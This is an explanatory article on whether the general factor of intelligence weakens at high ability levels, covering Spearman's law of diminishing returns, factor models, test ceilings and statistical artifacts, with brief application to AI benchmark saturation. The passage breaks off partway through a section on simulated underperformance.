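# Whether general ability fragments at high levels, and what that means for measuring superhuman AI

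## General ability, factor loadings and test ceilings

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the differences between people that are common to a varied set of mental tests. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, proposed it in 1904 after noticing that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. In 1927 he added a claim that researchers still dispute, that g explains less of the variation in test scores among able people than among less able ones. If he was right, and the trend continues further up the scale, a single number that describes most people's abilities tolerably well will describe exceptional people's badly. This is hard to check because test-makers write most tests for the ordinary range of ability, and almost everyone near the top of that range gets almost every question right.

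Psychologists developed these ideas to measure people. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI systems, some of which outscore people on the tests. For those systems, the difficulty of measuring ability at the top of the scale becomes the main problem.

### Tests that rise and fall together

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Negative values are rare among mental tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) defines the positive manifold as the pattern in which different cognitive tests all correlate positively with one another.

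The pattern extends even to simple physical tests. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, printed the results of 12 short tests that Abelson gave to 78 schoolchildren. After an adjustment for measurement error, naming opposites correlated at 0.78 with spotting absurdities, but tapping also correlated at 0.40 with naming opposites and at 0.29 with strength of grip. None of the 66 correlations was negative, and the weakest, between judging lengths and interpreting pictures, was 0.06.

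Spearman explained such tables by splitting every score into a part that depends on the person's amount of g, which is the same on every test, and a part, s, that is specific to the test. A test's factor loading measures how much g matters for that test. It is the test's correlation with g (*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, 2018). If only g links two tests, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The invented correlations that Spearman used to illustrate his method follow this rule exactly. The last row adds the loadings that reproduce them.

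| | Opposites | Completion | Memory | Discrimination | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Completion | 0.80 | – | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Memory | 0.60 | 0.48 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | – | 0.09 |
| Cancellation | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 | – |
| Loading on g | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Completion and memory, for instance, correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In real tables, however, two tests that resemble each other, such as crossing out every "a" on a page and crossing out every "e", correlate more than g alone would predict. Modern models therefore include a layer of broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between g and the individual tests.

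### How much the factor explains

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of that test's variance that g explains, and averaging the squares over all the tests gives the share for the whole set. In Spearman's invented table the squares are 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so g explains about 44% of the variance. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, did the same with real scores from about 27,000 British adults who had taken at least one of four tests. The loadings were 0.55 for completing patterns, 0.63 for matching symbols to digits, 0.53 for verbal and numerical reasoning, and −0.79 for joining numbers and letters in order. The last is negative only because the score is the time taken, so lower is better. The squares average 0.40, so g explains about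 40% of the variance in the four tests.

Many studies use a slightly different summary, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person, for a fixed overall size of the weights. Its share of the variance is its own variance (the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table) divided by the total variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this measure to AI models.

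The simplest case can be worked by hand. Take k tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at the same r. By symmetry the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Bringing the weights to standard size divides this by k and leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance of k rescaled tests is k, so the share explained is

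(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the general factor's share of the variance in scores is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%. If the correlations drop to 0.3, the share drops to 44%. A general factor "weakens" when its share falls in this way because the tests correlate less.

The formula also shows that these percentages depend on the number of tests. Five tests with no correlation at all still give 20%, because the first component always explains at least an equal share of the variance. Ten tests correlating at 0.3 give 37%, while five give 44%, so the share can fall simply because more tests were included. The percentages also depend on the method. A principal component mixes what the tests share with what is peculiar to each, so it comes out larger than a common factor from the same scores. Cox and colleagues calculated both, and got 55% for the component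 and 40% for the factor. Four tests that all correlated at 0.4 would give the same two figures. For human test batteries in general, Conway and colleagues put the usual share at 40–60%.

### A description of a population

All of these numbers describe differences between people. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no variance for a factor to explain, however high the scores were, and it makes no sense to say that 40% of one person's ability is g. The numbers also depend on who is in the sample. The volunteers in the UK Biobank study were between 44 and 81 years old, and when Cox and colleagues corrected the scores for age and sex, the factor's share fell from 40% to 32%, partly because age differences had contributed to the correlations among the four tests.

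We also can't infer what produces a factor from its strength. Spearman suspected that a kind of mental energy produced g, but he called g itself "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude". In 1916 his contemporary Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that the mind contains a great many small elements and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap, and no general ability is needed. Conway and colleagues report that both accounts are statistically sufficient to explain the positive manifold. A third possibility is that separate abilities strengthen one another. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes how a dense network of this sort can produce a general factor without a common cause.

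The general factor itself is still a solid finding. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) reports that when a large sample takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two resulting g factors correlate highly, but it calls the cause of the shared variation a mystery. This matters for whether ability fragments at high levels, because a trend in g seen among some people need not hold for people of higher ability, let alone for machines, unless whatever produces the trend is also present in them.

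### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Abelson also gave his tests to 22 children whom schools at the time classed as mentally defective. The average correlation between tests was 0.466 among the 78 other children and 0.782 among these 22. By the formula above, with 12 tests, those averages correspond to a first component that accounts for roughly 51% and 80% of the variance. Spearman found the same pattern elsewhere. A sentence-completion test correlated with g at 0.88 among schoolchildren and 0.53 among university students, and a test of memory for digits at 0.41 and 0.22. He concluded that correlations shrink in just those groups that have more g.

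To explain it, he borrowed the law of diminishing returns from economics and compared the mind to a ship's engine. A ship doing 15 knots can gain another five by burning more coal, but doubling the extra coal will not double the extra speed. Similarly, he wrote, the more energy a person already has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments of it". Applying this analogy about a single engine to evidence about groups takes a further step. If extra g adds less and less to a score, then g contributes nearly the same amount to the scores of two able people, even if they differ in g. The remaining difference in their scores comes mostly from abilities specific to each test. These need not agree from one test to the next, so the correlations between tests fall.

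Psychologists now call this pattern ability differentiation, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Spearman's own evidence for it was thin, with only 22 children in the most striking group. University entrance examinations also remove weaker candidates, and he acknowledged that this selection alone would lower correlations among students. He doubted that selection explained the whole pattern, but said only that a genuine law was possible. Larger modern studies tend to find that correlations weaken somewhat as ability rises, though the size of the effect depends heavily on researchers' methods.

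### What a test ceiling does

Two pupils might both answer all 20 questions on an arithmetic test correctly, even though one would solve only four of 20 harder questions and the other would solve 18. The test doesn't show this difference because of a ceiling effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (2019) describes this effect as a bunching of scores near the maximum, where the measure no longer responds to the underlying quantity, here arithmetic ability.

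A test ceiling can begin to lower correlations before scores reach the maximum. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (2026), mathematically gifted children averaged 16.6 on an arithmetic subtest with a maximum score of 19. According to the study, the compressed scores probably lowered that subtest's correlations with the others. Even a few perfect scores have some effect. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* (2025) describes its correlations as underestimates because some pupils got full marks, although fewer than about 5% did so on any one ability test.

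An item response model makes the loss exact. It is a formula for the chance that a given test-taker answers a given question, or item, correctly. The simplest, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised, is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty lie on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A test-taker one unit above the item has a 73% chance, and one four units above has a 98% chance. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

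On a test of 100 items, all of difficulty 0, test-takers with abilities 0 and 1 can expect scores of 50 and 73. The gap of 23 points is more than three times the typical size of the chance variation in it. Test-takers with abilities 4 and 5 are just as far apart in ability, but they can expect 98.2 and 99.3, a gap of about one point, which is smaller than the chance variation in it. On a test of 100 items of difficulty 4.5, the same two people can expect about 38 and 62. The first test had no items hard enough to reveal the difference between them. Later work turns this idea into a measure of how informative each item is at each level of ability.

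The formula ignores lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and differences in how well items separate strong test-takers from weak ones, both of which matter in practice. It also gives each test-taker a single ability, which is reasonable as long as the items all draw on much the same ability. That may no longer be true if abilities separate at high levels.

### Two questions that look alike in the data

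Correlations between tests can be lower in a high-scoring group because abilities really are less closely related among the most able, or because the tests stop registering differences among them. Either can be true without the other. They are hard to tell apart because both produce a curve that flattens towards the top. In Spearman's engine analogy, extra ability adds less and less to performance because of how the mind works, whereas under a test ceiling it adds less and less to the score because the items are too easy.

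Fogarty and Stankov (1995) raised this objection to the law in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*. They argued that ranking very able people with ordinary intelligence tests is like holding a weightlifting competition with moderate weights. Heavier weights would separate the strong lifters, while the weak ones would all fail. Harder tests might likewise produce higher correlations in the able group than in the less able one. The obvious check is to give the able group such tests. If the correlations rise, the test ceiling was at least part of why they were low. If they stay low on tests with plenty of room at the top, the case that abilities really separate is much stronger, provided that the kind of selection Spearman worried about isn't also lowering the correlations.

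Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, also tend to correlate positively, as Krakauer found. The stronger the general factor is, the better a model's results on work that is easy to mark, such as mathematics with known answers, predict how good it is at work that is hard to mark. If the factor weakens among the strongest systems, these predictions become less reliable for the models that people are least able to check directly, and a single ranking of the "most capable" models would hide their different strengths.

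When models score near a test's ceiling, evaluators cannot tell strong models apart or measure how far any of them has moved beyond the best people. Krakauer treats a benchmark as no longer distinguishing between models once scores pass about 90%. Two models at 98% and 99% may be almost equal in ability or very far apart, and comparing them with a person who scores 95% does not help evaluators decide which. Correlations between such benchmarks can also be weaker among the newest models, even if those models are as general as their predecessors.

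People in a psychological study are roughly independent draws from a natural population, whereas developers build each AI model to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text and tune them with known benchmarks in view. Krakauer points out that mixing early models that are bad at everything with late models that are good at everything inflates the correlations between tests. A general factor among AI models may therefore partly reflect when each model was built, much as the general factor in the UK Biobank tests partly reflected age.

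## Evidence that the general factor weakens as human ability rises

Spearman's most striking evidence for diminishing returns came from 22 children. Later researchers have used samples of thousands or tens of thousands, and most have found a milder form of the same trend. The older method is to sort people into groups by ability and compare how strongly the tests correlate in each group. More recent studies fit one factor model to everyone and let the influence of g on each test change gradually with ability.

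### Comparing high and low scorers

A split-group study uses a large sample of people who have all taken the same tests. The researchers rank everyone by their score on one test and divide them into groups. They then calculate the correlations among the other tests within each group. If the law holds, these correlations will be lower in the more able groups.

The sorting test has to be left out of the analysis because people in the same group have similar scores on it by design, and a test on which people hardly differ can't correlate much with anything. The other tests have a weaker form of this problem because they correlate with the sorting test. If one group spans a narrower range of ability than another, its correlations will tend to be lower for that reason alone. Researchers can correct for this effect, called range restriction, with a formula that estimates what the correlations would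 have been in a group with the normal spread.

In 1989 Detterman and Daniel used this design on the norming samples (the representative groups whose scores set the average) of two Wechsler intelligence tests, one for adults and one for children. *Differences in Heritability Across Groups Differing in Ability* (Detterman, Thompson and Plomin, 1990) reports that across five groups, the average correlation between subtests fell steadily as IQ rose, and the correlations were more than twice as large in the low-IQ groups as in the high-IQ groups. This was true with or without the correction for range restriction.

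Detterman and colleagues repeated the analysis on 140 pairs of twins aged 6 to 12, counting each twin as a separate person. They grouped the children by vocabulary score into bands equivalent to IQs below 76, 76–90, 91–110, 111–125 and above 125. Correlations again tended to be higher in the less able groups, but the average correlation in the bottom band was lower than the trend predicts. The researchers attributed this to the small number of children in that band, which is plausible because the twins' average IQ was about 105.

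Dividing a sample into two groups gives a smaller contrast, because each group includes many people close to the average. Deary and colleagues did this in 1996 with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who had taken eight aptitude tests. They first split the children by verbal reasoning and extracted a principal component from the other seven tests, then split them by two other tests instead. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, give the share of variance that the component explained in each group.

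| Test used to split the sample | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Space relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |

If every pair of seven tests correlates at 0.34, the formula for equally correlated tests gives a general component of 43.6%. If every pair correlates at 0.26, it gives 36.2%. So the correlations were about a quarter lower among the children with better verbal reasoning, but still well above zero, which would give a general component of 14%. The choice of test used to sort the children also matters about as much as their ability. High scorers on space relations have a larger general component than low scorers on verbal reasoning, so only comparisons within a row are evidence about the law.

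The difference can be too small to establish with fewer tests and more cautious statistics. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) studied British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with between about 800 and 4,000 children in each analysis. The children took two verbal and two nonverbal tests at each age. Arden and Plomin adjusted the scores on each test to follow a normal curve, split the children at the median of the test with the highest loading, and extracted a component from the other three. This component explained more variance in the less able half at every age and in both sexes, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, and mainly among girls.

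Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled results from 408 studies in 106 articles published over 100 years. The average correlation between tests and the average loading on g both fell as the ability of the samples rose. The effect stayed nearly constant throughout the century, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one generation of tests. However, this constancy does not rule out an error that researchers repeated throughout the period.

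### Letting a test's loading change with ability

Splitting a sample at the median wastes information, because a child just above the median counts the same as the best in the country, while a child one mark lower goes into the other group. More seriously, lower correlations among able people do not necessarily mean that g has less influence on their scores. Correlations also fall if the part of each score that is specific to the test varies more among able people, or if able people differ less in g.

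Molenaar and colleagues, in *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010), set out five ways in which such a pattern can arise, and showed that a method called moderated factor analysis can test them. In an ordinary factor model, a person's score on a test is

score = constant + λ₁ × g + residual.

Here λ₁ is the test's loading, and the residual is whatever g does not explain. Because λ₁ is the same for everyone, an extra unit of g adds the same amount to the expected score of a weak test-taker and a strong one. But this is exactly what Spearman denied. The simplest way to let the loading vary is to add a squared term:

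score = constant + λ₁ × g + λ₂ × g² + residual.

The straight line relating g to the score is now a curve. With g and the scores measured in standard deviations from the average, the slope of the curve at any level of g is λ₁ + 2λ₂g. At average ability g is 0, so the slope is λ₁. If λ₂ is negative, the curve gets flatter as ability rises, as the law predicts. If λ₂ is zero, the law does not hold for that test. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* describes a version by Tucker-Drob that adds terms for age and for age multiplied by g, so that changes with age aren't mistaken for changes with ability.

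This design needs no cut-off or sorting test, and everyone in the sample contributes to the estimate. But it needs a large sample, because a slight bend in a line is hard to detect. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, cite a calculation that a study needs at least 1,450 participants for a better than 80% chance of detecting ability differentiation.

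In an early study, Molenaar and colleagues analysed one data set with both the traditional method and their own. They concluded that the traditional results can mislead, and found only weak evidence that g matters less among more able people. In 2021, Sorjonen and colleagues still judged that studies with the newer methods had not supported the law very consistently. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review by the University of Trier psychologist Moritz Breit and colleagues, was more favourable to the law. It included only methodologically sound work, which left 33 reports covering 51 studies and 264,300 people. Most of the results supported ability differentiation, in both children and adults, and the reviewers judged the effects large enough to matter in practice.

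Bardach and colleagues estimated the bend, λ₂, separately for every test in every round, using data on 17,979 American children who took tests in up to seven rounds between starting kindergarten and the spring of fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, repeating numbers backwards (a measure of working memory) and sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing. The model gave each subject area its own factor alongside g. Of the 34 estimates, 26 were negative, six were not significantly different from zero, and two were positive, both from the start of kindergarten. The unweighted average of all 34 is about −0.07.

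The fifth-grade estimates vary a great deal between tests. The last two columns of the table apply the slope formula to them.

| Fifth-grade test | Loading at average ability (λ₁) | λ₂ | Slope 1 SD below average | Slope 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.84 | −0.120 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Reading | 0.83 | −0.001 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Science | 0.78 | −0.094 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Numbers backwards | 0.60 | −0.076 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
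| Card sorting | 0.47 | −0.143 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

(SD stands for standard deviation. A slope can exceed 1, unlike a correlation, because it measures how many points a score gains per unit of g.)

Reading showed no weakening by fifth grade, while in mathematics the slope nearly halved between children a little below average and children a little above. Card sorting showed the steepest relative fall, but the task's scoring may contribute to it, since speed counts only for children who get more than 80% of the cards right. Bardach and colleagues also had only one test for each academic subject, so they could not tell whether a result in mathematics, for example, reflected mathematical ability or the particular test.

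The American norming sample for the Differential Ability Scales, a set of tests for children, shows the same pattern. *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores* compares straight-line and curved models of five composite scores from that sample, in four age groups between 5 and 17. The curved models fitted better, and the scores' loadings on g fell as g rose.

### How large the effect is

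*General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* gives the best estimate of the average effect in young people. It is a meta-analysis of 29 samples from the norming of 20 German tests, with 42,207 children and adolescents. The researchers fitted a nonlinear factor model to individual scores in each sample, rather than collecting published summaries, and then pooled the coefficients. The estimate is more trustworthy because they analyzed every sample the same way and because norming samples represent the whole population, not just people who were easy to recruit. The pooled λ₂ was −0.046, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to −0.028. Findings on age are less consistent, with no reliable trend in these samples but higher loadings among older people in Blum and Holling's samples.

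It is easy to misread a coefficient like this by a factor of two. Researchers sometimes describe the loading itself as changing with ability, and write the model as (λ₁ + λ₂g) × g. Multiplied out, this is the same equation as before. For a test with a loading of 0.70, the expression in brackets is 0.61 at two standard deviations above average and 0.79 at two below. But those figures are the average slopes between the middle of the scale and each of these points. How much a small difference in g matters to people who are already at that level depends on the slope at the point itself:

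- two standard deviations above average: 0.70 − (2 × 0.046 × 2) = 0.52
- two standard deviations below average: 0.70 + (2 × 0.046 × 2) = 0.88

In this calculation, λ₂ is the weight on g², as in the model that Bardach and colleagues used, and g and the scores are in standard deviations. Across the confidence interval, the upper slope ranges from 0.44 to 0.59.

We can convert these slopes back into correlations by imagining three groups, centred on low, average and high ability, that each vary as much in g as the whole population. We also assume that the slope is constant within each group and that the residual variance stays at 0.51, its value for a test with a loading of 0.70. The correlation between two such tests is then s²/(s² + 0.51), where s is the slope in that group.

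| | 2 SD below average | Average | 2 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on g | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between two tests | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| First component's share in ten tests | 64% | 54% | 41% |
| Share of variance in the total of ten tests that g explains | 94% | 91% | 84% |

The general factor weakens as ability rises, but it does not vanish. The correlation between tests falls substantially, by more than 40%, from the low group to the high group. But tests that correlate at 0.34 still have a good deal in common, and adding up ten of them cancels out much of what is specific to each. In this idealised case, the total score remains a good measure of g even at an IQ of about 130.

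The figures for adults may be larger. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), Breit and colleagues extended the analysis to German norming samples for the Wechsler tests, with 4,129 participants aged from two to nearly 90. They found ability differentiation at all ages, with particularly large effects in young adults. Petrova (2026), in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, reports that the effect was fairly stable during childhood, rose sharply from mid-adolescence to the late twenties, and then moderated. An average for children and adolescents could therefore understate how much g weakens as ability rises among people who take university entrance tests or apply for their first jobs.

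The Wechsler study is less independent of the 29-sample meta-analysis than it may look, because both use German norming data that include children, and some of the same children may be in both. The Wechsler tests also leave out some abilities, such as auditory processing and the fluent retrieval of words or ideas from memory.

According to Petrova, g is "dramatically weaker" in highly capable people, so a single IQ score has a much higher margin of error for them. Petrova is right about the direction, because a total score measures g less precisely when its parts correlate less. But "dramatically" is too strong, because the children's data suggest a moderate loss of precision, from 91% to 84% in the example above. The Wechsler researchers suggest that psychologists use margins of error that depend on a person's age and level of ability, instead of one margin for everybody. That is sensible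 whether the loss is moderate or dramatic.

Neither data set provides much evidence about the very top. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above average, and about 0.13% are more than three above. That would be roughly 960 and 57 children out of 42,207, and about 94 and six people out of the 4,129 in the Wechsler study. Because the equation has a single squared term, the slope has to change at the same rate all along the scale, so the many children of low and middling ability largely determine the estimate for the few at the top. A negative λ₂ could come from unusually strong correlations among the least able, with little change between good and exceptional test-takers. Detterman and Daniel found a decline across all five of their groups, which is evidence against this explanation, but their highest group began at an IQ of only about 125.

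### Findings that go against the trend

Results from the Wechsler tests conflict. In earlier editions, Detterman and Daniel found correlations more than twice as high in low-ability groups as in high-ability groups. Researchers who analysed later editions found no evidence that the general factor weakens as ability rises. They used large norming samples from the United States, Canada and Australia for the children's test, and from those countries and the Netherlands for the adult test.

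Results can also differ between samples analysed by the same team. Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, fitted nonlinear factor models to data from 7,127 American students and 1,506 German ones. The American data supported ability differentiation, more so among older adolescents, while the German data provided little evidence of it. The German sample was barely above the minimum size that Bardach and colleagues cite, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The American result also deserves more weight because those students took an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well. This makes a test ceiling less likely to explain the weaker general factor among high scorers.

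*SAT Predicts GPA Better for High Ability Subjects* (Coyle, Snyder and colleagues, 2011) reports that scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlated more strongly with college grades in a high-ability group than in a low-ability group. The data came from a national survey of young Americans, and the researchers divided the sample by g, which they measured with a separate battery of tests. Because the SAT depends heavily on g, one might expect the opposite result if g matters less among able people.

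This result counts against using the law to argue that admissions tests stop working for the best applicants. It is weaker evidence against the law itself, which concerns how mental tests relate to one another. Grades depend on much besides g, and a test can predict them better in one group because the other things it measures matter more there. The study also found that the SAT's correlation with g was the same in both groups. This is stronger evidence against the law, which predicts a lower correlation in the more able group. However, everyone with college grades had got into college, so even the low group must have contained few of the very low scorers among whom Detterman and Daniel found the highest correlations.

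A study of school mathematics found the opposite. In *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025) compared pupils in the bottom quarter, middle half and top quarter of general ability in two American norming samples of 4,470 and 3,891 children. To limit range restriction, they grouped the pupils using seven tests that they left out of the ability measures. General ability had a stronger relative effect on mathematics among less able pupils, while broad abilities, such as reasoning or processing speed, had a stronger relative effect among average and able pupils. This fits the law, but the study covered children across the whole range of ability, whereas Coyle and colleagues studied people who had reached college.

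Coyle later tested for curvature directly in *Relations among General Intelligence (g), Aptitude Tests, and GPA*, using much larger samples of 1,950 and 160,670 people. Adding a squared term to a straight-line relation between g, aptitude tests and college grades explained, on average, less than 1% of additional variance, and he concluded that the results don't support the law.

That conclusion does not follow from the size of the number. If g is normally distributed with a variance of 1, g² has a variance of 2, so a squared term with a coefficient of −0.046 accounts for 2 × 0.046², or about 0.4%, of the variance in a test. An effect as large as the one in the German norming samples would also have fallen below Coyle's 1%. Most people are close to average, where the curve and the straight line almost coincide, so a curve that barely improves predictions for the whole population can still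 lower a loading from 0.88 near the bottom of the scale to 0.52 near the top. Coyle's result does rule out a large departure from a straight line, such as a threshold above which extra ability makes no difference.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from the tests. In the meta-analysis of German norming samples, the size of the effect differed between families of tests but rarely between types of ability, so the way people construct and score the tests is a likely source of at least part of the difference. If g had weakened much more for memory than for reasoning across all the test families, the cause would probably be something about the children.

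## How ceilings, skew and selection can imitate the weakening

The way people design and score tests can change the size of the effect. It can also create the effect in data where abilities are just as closely related at the top as at the bottom, and so can the choice of whom to test. Researchers have built several of these faults into simulated data, where they know the true structure. The simulations show how large a false effect each fault produces and, in some cases, how to tell it from a real one.

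### Too few hard questions

Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and each has 100 items of difficulty 0, as in the earlier Rasch example. Half the people who take them have an ability of 0 and an expected score of 50, and the other half have an ability of 1 and an expected score of 73. The gap between these expected scores gives the scores a variance of about 133 (the square of half the gap), and luck adds about 22. The correlation between the tests is the share of the variance that comes from ability, 133/155, or 0.86.

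If the two abilities are 4 and 5 instead, the score gap shrinks to about one point. Ability then contributes 0.32 to the variance and luck contributes 1.2, so the same two tests correlate at 0.21. With items of difficulty 4.5, the tests correlate more strongly at the higher abilities.

| Correlation between two tests of the same ability | Abilities of 0 and 1 | Abilities of 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
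| Items of difficulty 0 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Items of difficulty 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Only one ability is involved, and it varies by the same amount in both groups. A researcher with only the easy tests would still see a large weakening.

Fogarty and Stankov's weightlifting argument leads to the same prediction. A burst of extra energy helps a weak person lift a moderate weight, but it helps with a heavy weight only if the person was already strong enough to nearly lift it. They therefore expected harder tasks to correlate better among able people than among less able ones.

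To test this, the researchers made tasks harder by having teenage boys do two at once. In one pair, the boys looked for simple figures hidden in a complex drawing while listening for the note that changed when a short tune was repeated. In the other, they spotted which letter in a set had changed while working out the new order of three notes. The researchers picked the boys from a group of 141, aged about 15, at an Australian private school. They chose 25 whose verbal and numerical scores corresponded to IQs above 112 and 20 whose scores corresponded to IQs below 88.

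Scores correlated more strongly among the able boys than among the less able boys, the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts. Among the able boys, scores on the two pairs of tasks correlated at 0.44 with each other, and at 0.46 and 0.63 with a general aptitude score. Among the less able boys, all three correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03. The first component explained 67% of the variance in the able group and 37% in the other. Three unrelated measures would give 33%, so the less able boys' scores had almost nothing in common. When the boys did the tasks one at a time, the first component explained 58% and 39%.

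But the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval is 0.05 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.44 among 25 boys, and −0.46 to 0.43 for the correlation of −0.02 among 20 boys. Fogarty and Stankov report a significant difference on a one-sided test (z = 1.70). The standard formula gives 1.52 for these correlations and group sizes, just below the 1.64 needed for significance. Their other test, which compared all three correlations at once, found no significant difference (p = 0.16).

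The results also fit the weightlifting argument less well than they appear to. If the tasks had been too hard for the less able boys, luck would have determined most of their scores, which would have been inconsistent across the items within each task. But scores were fairly consistent, and about equally so in both groups, with reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.83 among the less able boys and 0.65 to 0.87 among the able ones. The less able boys' rankings still differed from task to task, which difficulty doesn't explain but chance might.

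Fogarty and Stankov's second study used tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as checking whether two numbers match, so that people differ mainly in speed. They used a battery of other tests to identify 28 high scorers and 29 low scorers among 179 people, most of them psychology students. The first component of the speed tests explained 60% of the variance among the high scorers and 58% among the low scorers. They took this as further evidence that the weakening disappears when tests separate people equally well at all levels.

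This study was also too small to settle the matter. Its low scorers had IQs of about 92 to 103, so they were of average ability, and its high scorers were all above 125. In the idealised example based on the German norming samples, two tests correlate at 0.49 at average ability and at 0.34 two standard deviations higher. With groups of 28 and 29, that difference is only about two-thirds of its standard error, so the study would usually not have detected a difference of that size.

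A more lasting objection is that the older evidence depends heavily on people of very low ability. Fogarty and Stankov quote the average correlations that Detterman and Daniel found in their five groups, before correction for measurement error. From the lowest group to the highest, these were 0.42, 0.29, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.22 on the children's test, and 0.56, 0.37, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.26 on the adults'. More than 60% of the fall on each test is between the lowest group and the next one up, and the correlations do not fall between the top two. The trend across all five groups is therefore weak evidence that correlations keep falling among people who are already well above average.

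### Skewed scores

Scores are positively skewed when most people do poorly and a few are far ahead, as on a hard test, and negatively skewed when most do well and a few trail far behind, as on an easy one. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns: A statistical artifact?*, simulated skewed subtests and compared high and low scorers in the traditional way. Positive skew produced a false weakening among high scorers, and negative skew produced the reverse. The skew was well within the range researchers usually consider harmless. Murray and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in real data from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart.

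Hard tests cause the false weakening here, unlike in the ceiling example, where easy tests caused it. This is probably because a positively skewed scale stretches out the top scores, so a few extreme scorers strongly affect the correlation in the upper half. Someone with an extreme score on one test usually has a less extreme score on another, which lowers the correlation.

An excess of easy items squeezes the top scores together instead. Korneev, Krichevets and Ushakov (2019) simulated this in *Закон убывающей отдачи Спирмена* and found no false weakening: the loading on g was 0.68 in the lower half of the sample and 0.71 in the upper half. This is compatible with the ceiling example because the simulation squeezed high scores without adding any chance variation. Easy tests lower the correlations among able people when the remaining gaps between their scores are small compared with the chance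 variation.

Curved factor models, which let the loading change with ability, have a different weakness, because skewed test scores can produce the same curve as a falling loading. Suppose that a person's performance on a test, t, rises in a straight line with g, with a loading of 0.7, but that an excess of easy items turns it into a recorded score of t − 0.06t². Among people with the same g, the average of t² is 0.49g² plus a constant, so the coefficient of g² in the recorded score is −0.06 × 0.49, or −0.029. This is nearly two-thirds of the −0.046 in the German norming samples, though the test has a skew of only −0.36. A skew of about −0.56 would produce the whole −0.046.

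Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) applied the same transformation to four simulated tests in *Moderated Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Non-Linear Effects in Intelligence Testing*, and their model estimated a coefficient of −0.033. Murray and colleagues found no curved loadings in their simulated data, but Sorjonen and Melin report in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* that the negatively skewed batteries in Murray and colleagues' study did have them.

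So positive skew tends to mislead researchers who split their samples, and negative skew those who fit curves. If both methods show a weakening in the same set of tests, skew alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### People who underperform on the day

Someone who has flu, is bored or doesn't understand the instructions tends to do worse on every test in a session. Sorjonen and Melin simulated this with groups of 10,000 people, each with a true level of g and scores on 15 tests, set to the usual IQ scale. They multiplied all of a person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.8, for instance, turns scores of 110 and 100 into 88 and 80. Because the multiplier lowers all of a person's scores together, it raises the correlation between tests, mostly among low scorers, where badly affected people tend to end up.

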